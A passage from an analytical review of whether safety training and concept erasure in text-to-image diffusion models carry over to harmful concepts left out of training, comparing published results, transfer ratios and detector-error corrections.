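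The scores in *Latent Guard* don't measure trained-in safety, however, because Latent Guard is a filter. It looks for concepts in the text encoder's representation of a prompt, and its score is the share of prompts it classifies correctly. The way CoPro divides its concepts can still be used to test generators.

Even that division can put closely related concepts on both sides. The 723 concepts are keywords from a language model, and they include both "fight" and "fighting". A random division could put "fight" in training and "fighting" in the test, where it would not really be a new concept. "Injury" and "scar", also on the list, raise the same problem for the image-based view, because a generator that has trained on pictures of injuries has very likely seen scars. Researchers should therefore group concepts that are close in wording or appearance, and hold out whole groups.

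Researchers could also measure how close each held-out concept is to the trained ones, in both text and pictures. The text score would be the similarity between the concept's text embedding and the nearest trained one. The picture score would be the similarity between the pictures that the original generator draws for the concept and the nearest training pictures. The word-based view predicts that suppression follows the text score, and the image-based view predicts that it follows the picture score. Most concepts will score high on both or low on both, so the informative ones are those that score high on one and low on the other.

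### Keeping related prompts on one side

Test material can also leak into training through translations and paraphrases. The clearest solution comes from work on language models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes MSAFETEMP, a collection of harmful and harmless requests in many languages. Its training material was built from 2,500 harmful English prompts, called seeds. A language model replaced the harmful phrases in each seed with labeled slots, such as one for an illicit substance, then translated the sentence around the slots and filled them again. With two paraphrases of each template and five sets of fillings, a seed can have 15 harmful versions in each of 44 languages, as well as harmless ones.

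The researchers then assigned 2,000 seeds to training and 500 to testing, and kept every prompt derived from a seed on the same side as that seed. This gave 1,473,095 training rows and 368,820 test rows, or about 740 rows per seed. If they had split the rows at random, nearly every test row would have had hundreds of training rows from the same seed. A model could then do well on a Korean test prompt because it had trained on the Finnish version.

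The split doesn't fully fit the present question because it divides seed requests rather than concepts, so one seed can be in the training set while another about the same harm is in the test set. Of the 500 test seeds, 112 concern erotic content, which is also the largest category in the full collection. The main test therefore uses new requests for familiar harms, in languages that also appear in training. A version for image generators would split by concept and keep everything derived from a concept in the same set, including synonyms, translations and any input images.

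### Changing one thing at a time

Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on its own test set and on two others, I2P and the 932-prompt Unsafe Diffusion set. People wrote the prompts in those two sets, while a language model wrote AlignGuard's. Liu and colleagues call both sets out-of-distribution and say that they include concepts AlignGuard never trained on. Both are useful for checking how well the training holds up on prompts from elsewhere, but the author, format and subject matter all change at once, and the prompts that contain a new concept aren't labelled. If suppression is weaker on I2P, any of these differences could be responsible.

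Neuwinger and colleagues solved a similar problem. For a second kind of harmful prompt, they had filled the slots with local groups, institutions and events and let the language model rephrase the sentence around them, so these prompts differed from the plain translations in two ways. To separate the effects of these changes, they made another version with the local names and the original wording. The table shows how often, in percent, two language models gave a harmful answer.

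| Version of the prompt | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General terms, original wording | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| Local names, rephrased | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Local names, original wording | 13.1 | 13.3 |

Neither change made much difference to the average, but of the requests that succeeded with either general terms or local names, fewer than half succeeded with both. Because the two kinds of prompt often failed on different requests, researchers should also compare results prompt by prompt. Image generators might likewise let through different harms under two wordings with the same unsafe rate.

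Filling the same templates with harmless words produces harmless requests in the same form. These are the equivalent of harmless neighbors, and a model that refuses them is refusing too much. But it is hard to make sure the requests are harmless. When safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some refusals that look excessive may be reasonable. Anyone who builds a set of harmless lookalikes for image generators can expect similar disputes, for example over whether a picture of a boxing match is harmless.

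To test whether suppression holds in another language, such as Hindi, a researcher has to translate the prompts and leave the model's weights unchanged. Alam and colleagues instead fine-tuned generators on non-English captions, which changes the weights.

### Relative reduction and transfer ratio

Test sets differ in how often they produce harm in the first place, so unsafe rates after training are not comparable on their own. Relative reduction adjusts for this. If safety training lowers the unsafe rate from $u_0$ to $u_1$ on the same prompts, it is

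$$R=1-\frac{u_1}{u_0}$$

The transfer ratio divides the relative reduction on new material by the relative reduction on material that the training covered:

$$T=\frac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{covered}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the suppression carried over in full, and 0 means that none of it did.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard lowered the unsafe rate from 0.51 to 0.07 on its own test set, a reduction of 86%. The rate fell from 0.36 to 0.11 on I2P and from 0.52 to 0.16 on Unsafe Diffusion, a 69% reduction on each. Dividing 69 by 86 gives a transfer ratio of about 0.8. The text of the AlignGuard paper gives 0.08 for I2P instead of 0.11, which would raise the I2P ratio to 0.90. But the paper's results table lists 0.08 as the I2P rate for SDXL, so the figure in the text may come from the wrong row.

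The next table applies the same arithmetic to the other results that Liu and colleagues report.

| Generator and method | Own test set | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | Ratio for I2P | Ratio for Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, AlignGuard | 0.51 → 0.07 | 0.36 → 0.11 | 0.52 → 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SD 2.1, AlignGuard | 0.51 → 0.12 | 0.35 → 0.12 | 0.55 → 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| SDXL, AlignGuard | 0.49 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.08 | 0.47 → 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
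| SD 1.5, ESD-u | 0.51 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.21 | 0.54 | 1.05 |
| SD 1.5, SLD | 0.51 → 0.27 | 0.36 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SD 1.5, UCE | 0.51 → 0.33 | 0.36 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The ratio can mislead when it is reported without the reductions used to calculate it. SLD, which steers the generator without changing its weights, has a perfect ratio on I2P because it removes a little under half of the harm everywhere. AlignGuard has a higher I2P ratio on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on 1.5, although it suppressed slightly less of the I2P harm on 2.1 (66% against 69%), because its reduction on the familiar prompts fell by more.

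Another reason the ratios for ESD-u and UCE mean less than AlignGuard's is that Liu and colleagues gave these methods only the names of the seven harm categories to erase, so AlignGuard's test set was new to both methods.

AlignGuard's ratios are highest on SDXL, where the quality of ordinary pictures also fell most. FID rose from 68.90 to 75.20, about five times the increase on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The trade-off view predicts this pattern, but two generators are far too few to establish it.

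### Whether the generator understood the prompt

Suppose that safety training lowers the unsafe rate for English prompts from 50% to 10%, while the rate in another language is 5% both before and after training. The relative reduction is 80% in English and zero in the other language, so the transfer ratio is zero. Testing only the trained generator would show that the other language has half the unsafe rate of English, but not that its rate was already that low before training.

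The likely explanation is that the generator understands few of the prompts. If it understands one in ten and draws something harmful for half of those, the unsafe rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. More generally, the unsafe rate is $u=kh$, where $k$ is the share of prompts the generator understands and $h$ is the unsafe rate among those. If safety training leaves $k$ unchanged, $k$ cancels out of the relative reduction in $u$, which is the main reason for using that measure across languages.

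Safety training can also change $k$, for example by crowding the embeddings together. Suppose the generator understood 80% of the prompts in some language before training and 40% afterwards, while the unsafe rate fell from 40% to 20%. The relative reduction is 50%, but the harm per understood prompt has not changed: 0.40/0.80 and 0.20/0.40 are both one half. Dividing by the understood share first gives a corrected figure, which here is zero:

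$$R_{\text{corrected}}=1-\frac{u_1/k_1}{u_0/k_0}$$

Researchers can estimate $k$ by giving the generator harmless prompts in the same language or wording, before and after training, and having people judge whether the pictures match the prompts. The estimate is approximate because the generator may handle a language's everyday words better than its words for violence.

Liu and colleagues report an extreme case in which they gave UCE all 723 concepts to erase. The unsafe rate fell to 0.02 on AlignGuard's test set and 0.03 on Unsafe Diffusion, which are relative reductions of 96% and 94% and give a transfer ratio of 0.98. By these figures, UCE is the best method in the comparison. But FID rose to 245.36 and the CLIP score fell from 33.52 to 3.06, because the pictures no longer had anything to do with the prompts. On I2P, the same generator still had an unsafe rate of 0.25, probably because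 the detectors are unreliable on damaged pictures.

### Prompts that produce little harm

The starting rate can be low because of the prompts as well as the model's competence. CoPro's prompts had an unsafe rate of 0.23, compared with 0.06 for 3,000 harmless captions. Liu and colleagues attribute the low rate to the language model that wrote CoPro's prompts, which apparently made them too mild. When they had the prompts rewritten with instructions to prefer the offensive sense of ambiguous words, the rate rose to 0.43.

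In principle, prompts that never produce harmful pictures don't affect the relative reduction, because they lower the harm rates before and after training by the same factor. But they leave fewer informative pictures and give the detector's mistakes more weight.

Keeping only the prompts that produced a harmful picture can make the harm rate appear to fall even without safety training. Suppose every prompt in a set leads to harm 30% of the time. A researcher generates one picture for each, keeps the prompts whose picture was harmful and records a starting rate of 100%. If the same generator then draws a new picture for each of these prompts, about 30% will be harmful, an apparent reduction of 70%. To avoid this, the researcher has to select the prompts with one batch of pictures and use new pictures to measure the rates both before and after safety training.

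### Mistakes by the detector

Nearly all these rates come from automatic detectors. Alam and colleagues checked theirs, a combination of NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, against the majority judgment of three people who labeled 250 images as safe or unsafe. The images covered nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood. The detectors wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful images caught, was 0.87 out of 1. They did worst on violence, with an F1 score of 0.82 and 17% of unsafe images missed.

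These two kinds of mistake have very different effects on relative reduction. Let $f$ be the share of safe images that the detector flags and $m$ the share of harmful images that it misses. If the true unsafe rate is $u$, the detector reports

$$q=(1-m)u+f(1-u)=f+(1-m-f)u$$

Solving for $u$ before and after training, and dividing, gives the true relative reduction:

$$1-\frac{u_1}{u_0}=\frac{q_0-q_1}{q_0-f}$$

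The misses have dropped out. The false alarms remain, and they matter most when the starting rate is low.

Suppose safety training lowers the true rate from 50% to 10% in English and from 10% to 2% in another language. The relative reduction is 80% in both, so all of the suppression has carried over. A detector with the error rates that Alam and colleagues found would measure a fall from 49.5% to 17.9% in English and from 17.9% to 11.6% in the other language. Those are reductions of 64% and 35%, a transfer ratio of 0.55, so a researcher would conclude that only about half of the suppression had carried over.

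The formula corrects this only if $f$ is the same for both kinds of prompt. Alam and colleagues took their 250 images from the kind of material their benchmark uses. Prompts in another language may produce pictures with different people, clothes and settings, and the detector may make more mistakes on those. A test across languages therefore needs people to check pictures from each language.

These error rates also don't apply to AlignGuard, because Liu and colleagues combined NudeNet with an older classifier, Q16. Alam and colleagues had replaced Q16 because other researchers found it unreliable. If the false-alarm rate were 0.10, AlignGuard's rate on its own test set could not be as low as 0.07. The 0.06 for harmless captions is a more suitable value for $f$. With it, AlignGuard's relative reductions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 become 98% on its own test set, 83% on I2P and 78% on Unsafe Diffusion.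 The transfer ratios are then 0.85 and 0.80, fairly close to the earlier estimate of about 0.8.

### Counting concepts instead of prompts

A test with 8,000 prompts provides less evidence than it appears to if they cover only 200 concepts, because the 40 prompts about each concept tend to succeed or fail together. If the generator has learned not to draw one kind of injury, it will probably refuse most of the 40 prompts for it, and the later refusals add little evidence to the first few.

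Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between prompts on the same concept. For $n$ prompts in groups of $m$, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.3, the 8,000 prompts give about as much information as 630 independent ones. Writing more prompts for the same 200 concepts hardly helps, since this effective number cannot exceed 200/0.3, or about 667. Doubling the number of concepts, with the same number of prompts for each, would double it. For testing whether suppression extends to new harms, the number of new harms therefore matters far more than the number of prompts about each.

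Neuwinger and colleagues account for this without guessing ρ. To estimate the uncertainty of a result, they draw seeds at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and keep all the descendants of each seed together. They recalculate the result for each of 2,000 such draws and see how much it varies. One of their test sets grows from 200 seeds to roughly 170,000 harmful prompts in 60 languages. On its translated prompts, Apertus-8B gave harmful answers 10.1% of the time, with an interval from 8.4% to 11.9%. Treating 170,000 prompts as independent would give a margin of about 0.15 percentage points either way, which is more than ten times too narrow.

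For an image generator, the same procedure would draw whole concepts, keeping each one's wordings, translations and pictures together. This matters even more for the transfer ratio than for a single rate, because both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain. With few held-out concepts, a ratio of 0.8 may be impossible to distinguish from 1.

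## Does suppression reach harmful concepts left out of training?

### From one kind of harm to another

Liu and colleagues tested each of AlignGuard's seven category LoRAs separately on prompts from all seven categories. Six of the categories were therefore absent from each LoRA's training, at least by label. The table gives the unsafe rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a row for each prompt category and a column for each LoRA. Bold marks each LoRA's result on its own category.

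| Prompts | No LoRA | Hate | Harassment | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Shocking | Illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.49 | **0.11** | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.15 | **0.16** | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Violence | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.20 | **0.16** | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
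| Sexual | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 | **0.16** | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.21 | **0.19** | 0.21 |
| Illegal | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 | **0.12** |

The LoRA trained on sexual content lowered the unsafe rate for violence prompts from 0.54 to 0.25, a relative reduction of 54%. The violence LoRA lowered it to 0.16, a reduction of 70%. Dividing the first reduction by the second gives a transfer ratio of about 0.76, and most other pairs of categories have a higher ratio. On average, a LoRA removed 68% of the harm in its own category and 63% in the other six.

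The matching LoRA was best in only two categories, hate and violence. On sexual prompts, the hate LoRA reached 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the sexual LoRA. On self-harm prompts, the self-harm LoRA did worse than five of the others and tied with the sixth. Results depended more on which LoRA was used than on what the prompts were about. The hate LoRA's worst result (0.19) is better than the self-harm LoRA's best (0.21). If each LoRA had learned one kind of harm and a little about related kinds, the bold figures should stand out much more than they do.

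### Shared features, tame pictures or the detector

Liu and colleagues attribute the spread to features that the categories share. Scenes of violence and self-harm often contain blood, so a LoRA that learns to avoid blood in one category also helps in the other. They also suggest that the hate category may include sexual slurs, which could explain the hate LoRA's success on sexual prompts. The explanation about blood fits the image-based view, but slurs are part of the captions' wording, so that explanation fits the word-based view at least as well.

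The categories also overlap. Liu and colleagues' published example prompts include a massacre in the street under hate and a bleeding victim under illegal activity. The hate LoRA was therefore probably trained on a good deal of violence, so its low rate on violence prompts (0.19) is weak evidence that suppression reaches unfamiliar harms.

Pictures of sex and violence have few visible features in common, so neither blood nor overlap explains the sexual LoRA very well. A simpler explanation is that all seven LoRAs learned to generate tamer pictures, because AlignGuard's very positive rewritten captions made the preferred pictures cheerful in every category. This would reduce every kind of harm by a similar amount.

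Some other measurements are evidence against an extreme version of this. The merged AlignGuard still draws varied pictures. A measure of the perceptual difference between its outputs stayed at 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell only from 0.62 to 0.59 on SDXL. The quality of its pictures for ordinary captions also stayed close to the original. But ordinary captions mostly describe mild scenes, so a generator that could no longer draw anything grim might still score well on them.

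The detectors are the remaining possible explanation. Liu and colleagues count a picture as unsafe if Q16 or NudeNet flags it, and neither detector checks for the particular harm the prompt asked for. If some violence prompts produce bare skin, the sexual LoRA could lower their unsafe rate without removing any violence. Q16 may also react to a dark or gloomy style, in which case a brighter picture of the same fight could go unflagged.

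Constant error rates can't be responsible, however. They shrink every difference between two measured rates by the same factor, and the two LoRAs started from the same rate on the same prompts, so the factor cancels:

$$T=\frac{q_0-q_{\text{sexual}}}{q_0-q_{\text{violence}}}=\frac{0.54-0.25}{0.54-0.16}=0.76$$

Only a detector whose errors depend on what the LoRA did to the pictures could distort this ratio.

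People could settle that question by marking whether each picture shows violence. To test for a general shift towards tame pictures, a researcher could train an eighth LoRA on harmless pairs, with sunny scenes as the preferred pictures and funerals, ruins and rainy streets as the rejected ones. If this LoRA also lowered the violence rate to about 0.25, a general shift would be enough to explain the sexual LoRA's result. If shared features were responsible instead, the eighth LoRA should have little effect on the violence rate, and the self-harm LoRA should suppress bloody violence much more than bloodless violence, such as a threat with a gun.

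A side experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the sexual LoRA's effect on other categories comes from its training pairs. They tested a published version of ESD-u that had erased only nudity, and the unsafe rate over their whole test set fell only from 0.51 to 0.48. If the seven categories are about equally large, that is roughly the drop expected if the rate for sexual prompts fell from 0.54 to 0.33 and the other six rates didn't change. The sexual LoRA's average unsafe rate over the seven categories was much lower, at 0.20. Suppressing sexual content evidently doesn't reduce violence by itself. ESD-u trains on one word and has no preferred pictures, while the LoRA trains on pairs in which the preferred picture is cheerful. The general shift therefore looks like the better explanation, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

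### New concepts within familiar categories

A developer who has listed the main categories of harm may still have missed many concepts within them. Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard with 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts left out of its training. The unsafe rate fell from 0.41 to 0.06 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.45 to 0.06 on SDXL. Taken at face value, suppression carried over fully to these concepts. The reductions were 85% and 87%, compared with 86% and 82% on the concepts used in training, which gives transfer ratios of 0.99 and 1.06.

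A rate of 0.06 is almost suspiciously low. The detectors also flag 6% of pictures from harmless captions, so no measurable harm remains. Liu and colleagues describe the test in a few sentences and don't say how similar the new concepts are to the 723 old ones. If a language model proposes another 200 harmful keywords after the first 723, many will probably closely resemble earlier ones. A general shift towards tame pictures, whatever the concept, would also produce this result.

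Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that suppression was clearly weaker for harmful concepts left out of training. Their method, PSA, adapts a generator's safety to its user by adding a second set of cross-attention weights. These weights take a description of the user as input, including the categories of harm the user wants to ban. They were trained with DPO on a dataset of 44,100 prompts and 810 harmful concepts, with the safe picture preferred if the user bans the concept and the unsafe one preferred if the user allows it. The strictest profile describes a five-year-old and bans all seven trained categories.

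Lei and colleagues tested 21 concepts that were not in the training list, three from each category. These include a guillotine execution, a burning cross, a swarm of paparazzi, decomposing roadkill and the wall of ice from flat-earth theories. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, judged whether each picture contained any of ten kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of SDXL images judged unsafe. SafetyDPO is the earlier name for AlignGuard, which Lei and colleagues retrained on their own data.

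| Method | Trained concepts | New concepts | Reduction, trained | Reduction, new | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 85.5 | | | |
| SafetyDPO | 48.5 | 62.1 | 42 | 27 | 0.65 |
| PSA, strictest profile | 12.4 | 35.2 | 85 | 59 | 0.69 |

Lei and colleagues measure the loss as the rise in the unsafe rate, which is 22.8 points for PSA and 13.6 for SafetyDPO. By that measure PSA, the stronger method, generalizes worse, but it also had more suppression to lose. Both methods kept roughly two thirds of their effect, and the difference between 0.65 and 0.69 means very little with only 21 concepts.

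PSA's user description names the banned categories, but this list probably doesn't explain why suppression carries over to new concepts. SafetyDPO gets no such list, and its transfer ratio is nearly the same. The list might still give PSA some help with new concepts, because the generator receives the word "violence" with every prompt, which could make it easier to suppress a guillotine that never appeared in training. The list does affect how much PSA suppresses. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version that received only the list lowered the unsafe rate from 78.5% to 29.4%, while a version that received only personal details such as age and religion lowered it to 51.2%.

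The most useful comparison here would be between the separate rates for guillotine executions and walls of ice, which the overall 35.2% average over 21 concepts hides. If the generator has learned what harm looks like, as the image-based view holds, it should strongly suppress a guillotine execution, which looks something like other executions. The view gives no reason to expect suppression of a wall of ice, which looks like any polar landscape and is propaganda only because of its association with a conspiracy theory. A concept removed from the training list can also still appear in the training pictures, since a picture made for another hateful concept can contain a burning cross.

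A ratio of 0.65 for SafetyDPO is hard to reconcile with the 0.99 calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures for the same method. The version that Lei and colleagues retrained was much weaker on prompts from Liu and colleagues' own dataset. It lowered the rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.432 to 0.363, a reduction of 16%, where Liu and colleagues had reported 86%. This may be because Lei and colleagues' training pictures came from FLUX. SafetyDPO normally learns from pictures that the generator itself has drawn, and training a generator to avoid pictures it would never have drawn may achieve little. However, PSA learned from the same FLUX pictures and lowered the rate to 0.129. Perhaps the settings didn't suit SafetyDPO. Each team also had an interest in its own method, and neither paper includes results from an independent group.

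### Whole categories left out of training

In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) left out entire categories. Their method puts a learned vector in front of the prompt's embeddings and leaves the generator's weights alone. To train the vector, they collected 572 harmful prompts about sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, and had a language model write a safe version of each. With $\epsilon^m$ for the generator's noise estimate on the harmful prompt, $\epsilon^s$ for the safe version and $\tilde\epsilon^m$ for the harmful prompt with the vector in front, they minimize

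$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^s\rVert^2-\lVert\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^m\rVert^2+M\right)$$

The loss reaches zero once the estimate is closer to the safe version than to the harmful one by a margin $M$. A second term keeps the estimates for safe prompts unchanged. The training uses only text and random noise, with no pictures.

They then tested the method on five I2P categories excluded from training: self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment. The unsafe rate fell from 14.5% to 2.0%, a reduction of 86%. In the four trained categories, the average rate fell from 38.2% to 2.4%, a reduction of 94%. Dividing the first reduction by the second gives a transfer ratio of 0.92. PromptGuard, an older method of the same type that learned its vectors from edited pictures, lowered the unsafe rate to 4.5% on the excluded categories and 6.2% on the trained ones,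 for a ratio of 0.82.

So the method that trained on text alone carried over at least as well as the one that trained on pictures. This doesn't fit the idea that a model can learn a harm in general form only from pictures. But the evidence is thin. If the test had about 200 pictures, as the published rates would suggest, the difference between 4.5% and 2.0% is nine unsafe pictures versus four. The excluded categories are also not all new, since "shocking" content must have a lot in common with the "disturbing" content in the training set.

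PromptSafe is also partly a filter. A separate classifier scores the prompt's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the method multiplies the vector by this score before using it, so harmless prompts get almost none of it. If the classifier recognizes a hateful prompt, the generator receives the full vector, and we can't tell how much of the success is due to the classifier. Jing and colleagues tested the vectors without the classifier, but on sexual prompts, which the training covered. Without it, the images matched their prompts less well and the unsafe rate was higher.

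### Offensive words that appear as lettering

Newer generators can draw legible text, so they can produce a picture of a harmless panda holding a sign with a slur on it. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) used this ability for an unusually clean test of new concepts. They collected 437 offensive English words and split them at random into 337 for training and 100 for testing. They put each word into 218 sentences asking for text on objects such as signs and shirts, which gave 73,466 training prompts and 21,800 test prompts.

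The method fine-tunes the two CLIP encoders in Stable Diffusion 3. A language model supplies a harmless replacement for each offensive word, close to it in meaning or grammar. Training then moves the embedding of the offensive prompt towards that of the harmless one. To measure the effect, software reads the lettering in the finished picture and compares it with the requested word. The method works well if the lettering changes a lot for the 100 offensive test words and very little for harmless words.

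Whether the method passes depends on the measure.

| Measure | Harmless words, before → after | Offensive test words, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Matching characters (F1, in percent) | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 |
| Edits needed to restore the word | 2.30 → 6.95 | 1.40 → 5.96 |
| Edits needed for the closest passage | 1.70 → 2.45 | 1.00 → 3.05 |

The harmless words degraded more than the offensive ones by the first measure, and equally by the second. Only the third, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, shows the intended pattern, with offensive words changing almost three times as much as harmless ones. They designed it because generators often add extra text around the requested word, as when a request for the word "Newspaper" produces a whole front page. The first two measures count this extra text as errors, while the third uses the passage closest to the requested word, which is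 a sensible reason to prefer it. If the third measure is right, the fine-tuned generator adds more extra text around harmless words but misspells offensive ones.

However, misspelled insults are still insults, and many remain readable with an average of three wrong letters. Kumar and colleagues show a test word that is still easy to recognize. The random split may also have put variants of the same insult in both the training and test sets. One would need the same measurements for the 337 training words to find out how much weaker the suppression is for new words.

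Still, this test can inform the word-based view in a way the others can't, because slurs give a generator no common visual harm to learn. The letters of one slur look no more like those of another slur than like those of a harmless word. If suppression does reach new slurs, it must do so through what the text encoder had already encoded about the words' meaning or use. That would fit the version of the word-based view in which suppression follows embeddings rather than exact words.

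Kumar and colleagues also tried Safe-CLIP, an earlier method that fine-tunes the text encoder with harmful and safe pictures and captions. By their own measure, it changed harmless and offensive lettering almost equally. But it lowered F1 by 24 points for harmless words and 33 for offensive ones, which looks more selective than the method designed for the task. The two measures give such different results that it would be rash to rank the methods.

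In the AAAI 2026 version of the paper, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues switched to training on pairs of pictures that are identical except for one word of lettering. They train the generator to draw the harmless picture when the prompt contains the offensive word. The training adds LoRAs only to the attention layers that other researchers had found responsible for lettering, in models such as SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Kumar and colleagues report that this also suppresses words that were not in the training set. The pairs are much more closely matched than AlignGuard's, so cheerful scenery can't explain the result. But the prompt still contains the offensive word during training, and the text encoder is still the only part of the system that could represent what two slurs have in common.

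### When the erased concept is a broad class

The evidence so far all shows at least some spread to new concepts, but *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, by Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), shows very little. They took 79 everyday objects in 11 classes, such as vehicles, food and furniture, and combined each with three sizes, three colors and three materials. Any attribute can also be left out, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 descriptions, from "car" to "small red wooden car". That makes 5,056 prompts, with four pictures for each.

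They then erased the name of a class, such as "vehicle", and prompted for pictures of its members. CLIP assigned each picture to one of the classes. The table shows the percentage of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that CLIP still assigned to the erased class. It omits RECE and SPM, a method that erases a concept with a small add-on adapter. Their results are similar.

| Method | Vehicle | Animal | Food | Furniture | Kitchen | Indoor |
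|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 92.6 | 94.3 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 86.0 |
| UCE | 94.2 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 97.0 | 63.1 | 61.6 |
| ESD | 94.0 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 66.1 | 62.2 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 89.7 | 88.0 | 93.6 | 58.9 | 57.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 93.2 | 93.1 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 64.9 | 60.7 |

Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on pictures of cars and bicycles. In seven of the 11 classes, members were still recognized more than 80% of the time under all six methods. (Saha and colleagues count six such classes in one place and eight in another.) Averaged over all the classes, the methods lowered the recognition rate by only 8% to 11%. The exceptions were kitchen items and indoor objects. These are loose categories, and CLIP may have had trouble assigning slightly damaged pictures to them.

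The methods worked much better when the prompt repeated the erased word. After Saha and colleagues erased an object such as "car" and asked for variants such as "red car", the recognition rate fell from 92.7% to between 23.1% and 34.4%, a reduction of 63% to 75%. Dividing the reduction for class members by this reduction gives a rough transfer ratio of 0.12 to 0.16, far below any ratio in the tests on harmful concepts. A red car is both a car and a vehicle, and both tests ask for the same picture. They differ in whether the prompt contains the erased word, which should matter if the word-based view is right.

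Even when the prompt included the erased name, suppression weakened as the description grew longer and less similar to that name. This may be because the words "small red wooden" shift CLIP's embedding of "car" away from the one the method edited.

The edits were strong enough to affect concepts that should have survived, whose recognition rate fell from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%. The damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one. For example, erasing "blue couch" could leave the generator unable to draw blue chairs. Suppression didn't follow any sensible boundary between wanted and unwanted pictures, since it could miss a bicycle when the target was "vehicle" but spoil a chair when the target was a couch. This supports the trade-off view's warning about damage, but not its assumption that the damage comes in exchange for broad suppression.

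Saha and colleagues also found that an erased object's attributes can move to something else in the picture. They erased "bench", asked for a wooden bench and a bird, and got a wooden bird. The original generator made this kind of mistake 35.0% of the time. Erasure raised the rate by between 17.13 percentage points (with UCE) and 26.08 points (with SPM), depending on the method. None of their objects was harmful, but the generator still follows the rest of the prompt after one noun is erased, so one that no longer draws the victim of an attack might still draw the blood on something else.

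Listing a concept's variants helped when the methods erased them one at a time. Saha and colleagues took the 63 descriptions of a couch that contain an attribute, such as "red couch", and erased them either in sequence or all at once. When asked for "a couch", the generators still drew couches after the simultaneous erasure, but after the sequential one only RECE and MACE produced anything like a couch. For teddy bears, sequential erasure succeeded with every method. Erasing variants in sequence is sometimes practical, but this result doesn't show that suppression spreads to new concepts, because all 63 descriptions contain the word "couch". The sequential version also edits the generator 63 times, and the comparison covers only how often the target came back, so the damage to other pictures may have been considerable.

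### Why the findings differ

Two differences could explain why new harms were mostly suppressed while members of an erased class were not. The first is how broad the training was. AlignGuard learned from thousands of pairs about 723 concepts, so a new harm is rarely far from one it was trained on. The methods that Saha and colleagues tested were given only a single name, such as "vehicle", which is far from "bicycle". Amara and colleagues' EraseBench results fit this explanation, since erasing "cat" by name suppressed most of its close variants.

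The other difference is between harms and objects. Many harms share visible parts, such as blood or naked skin, whereas a bicycle and a bus have little in common except wheels. Scoring also differs, because a picture of a fight can pass the harm test if it becomes a little milder, while a picture of a car passes the vehicle test only if the car is gone. A general shift towards tame pictures would therefore improve a generator's results on harms but not on vehicles.

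Erasing harms by name alone could separate the effect of breadth from that of the type of concept. Liu and colleagues and Lei and colleagues both did this as a comparison, giving ESD-u and UCE the names of seven categories, such as "violence" and "hate". If suppression spreads more easily among harms than among objects, erasing a category's name should suppress many of the concepts in it. The two teams used the same generator and detectors, prompts from the same dataset and nearly the same category names, but their results disagree.

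| Erasing seven category names | Liu and colleagues | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.51 | 0.432 |
| ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.419 |
| UCE | 0.33 | 0.419 |

In Liu and colleagues' test, ESD-u removed 57% of the harm and UCE removed 35%. In Lei and colleagues' test, each removed 3%, the same as erasing "vehicle" did. For ESD-u, the difference may be due to the strength of the edit, which was evidently much greater in Liu and colleagues' test. Their version lowered the CLIP score for ordinary captions from 33.5 to 29.6, while Lei and colleagues' version lowered it only from 33.4 to 33.0. Edit strength doesn't explain the difference for UCE, which lowered the CLIP score by a similar amount in both tests.

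Adding more names doesn't solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues gave ESD-u all 723 concepts, the unsafe rate fell to 0.10, but the CLIP score dropped to 19.0, meaning the pictures had largely stopped matching their captions. AlignGuard covered the same concepts with a CLIP score of 32.3. Covering more concepts seems to help only if the training can do so while keeping pictures matched to their captions, which seems easier with pairs of pictures than with a list of names.

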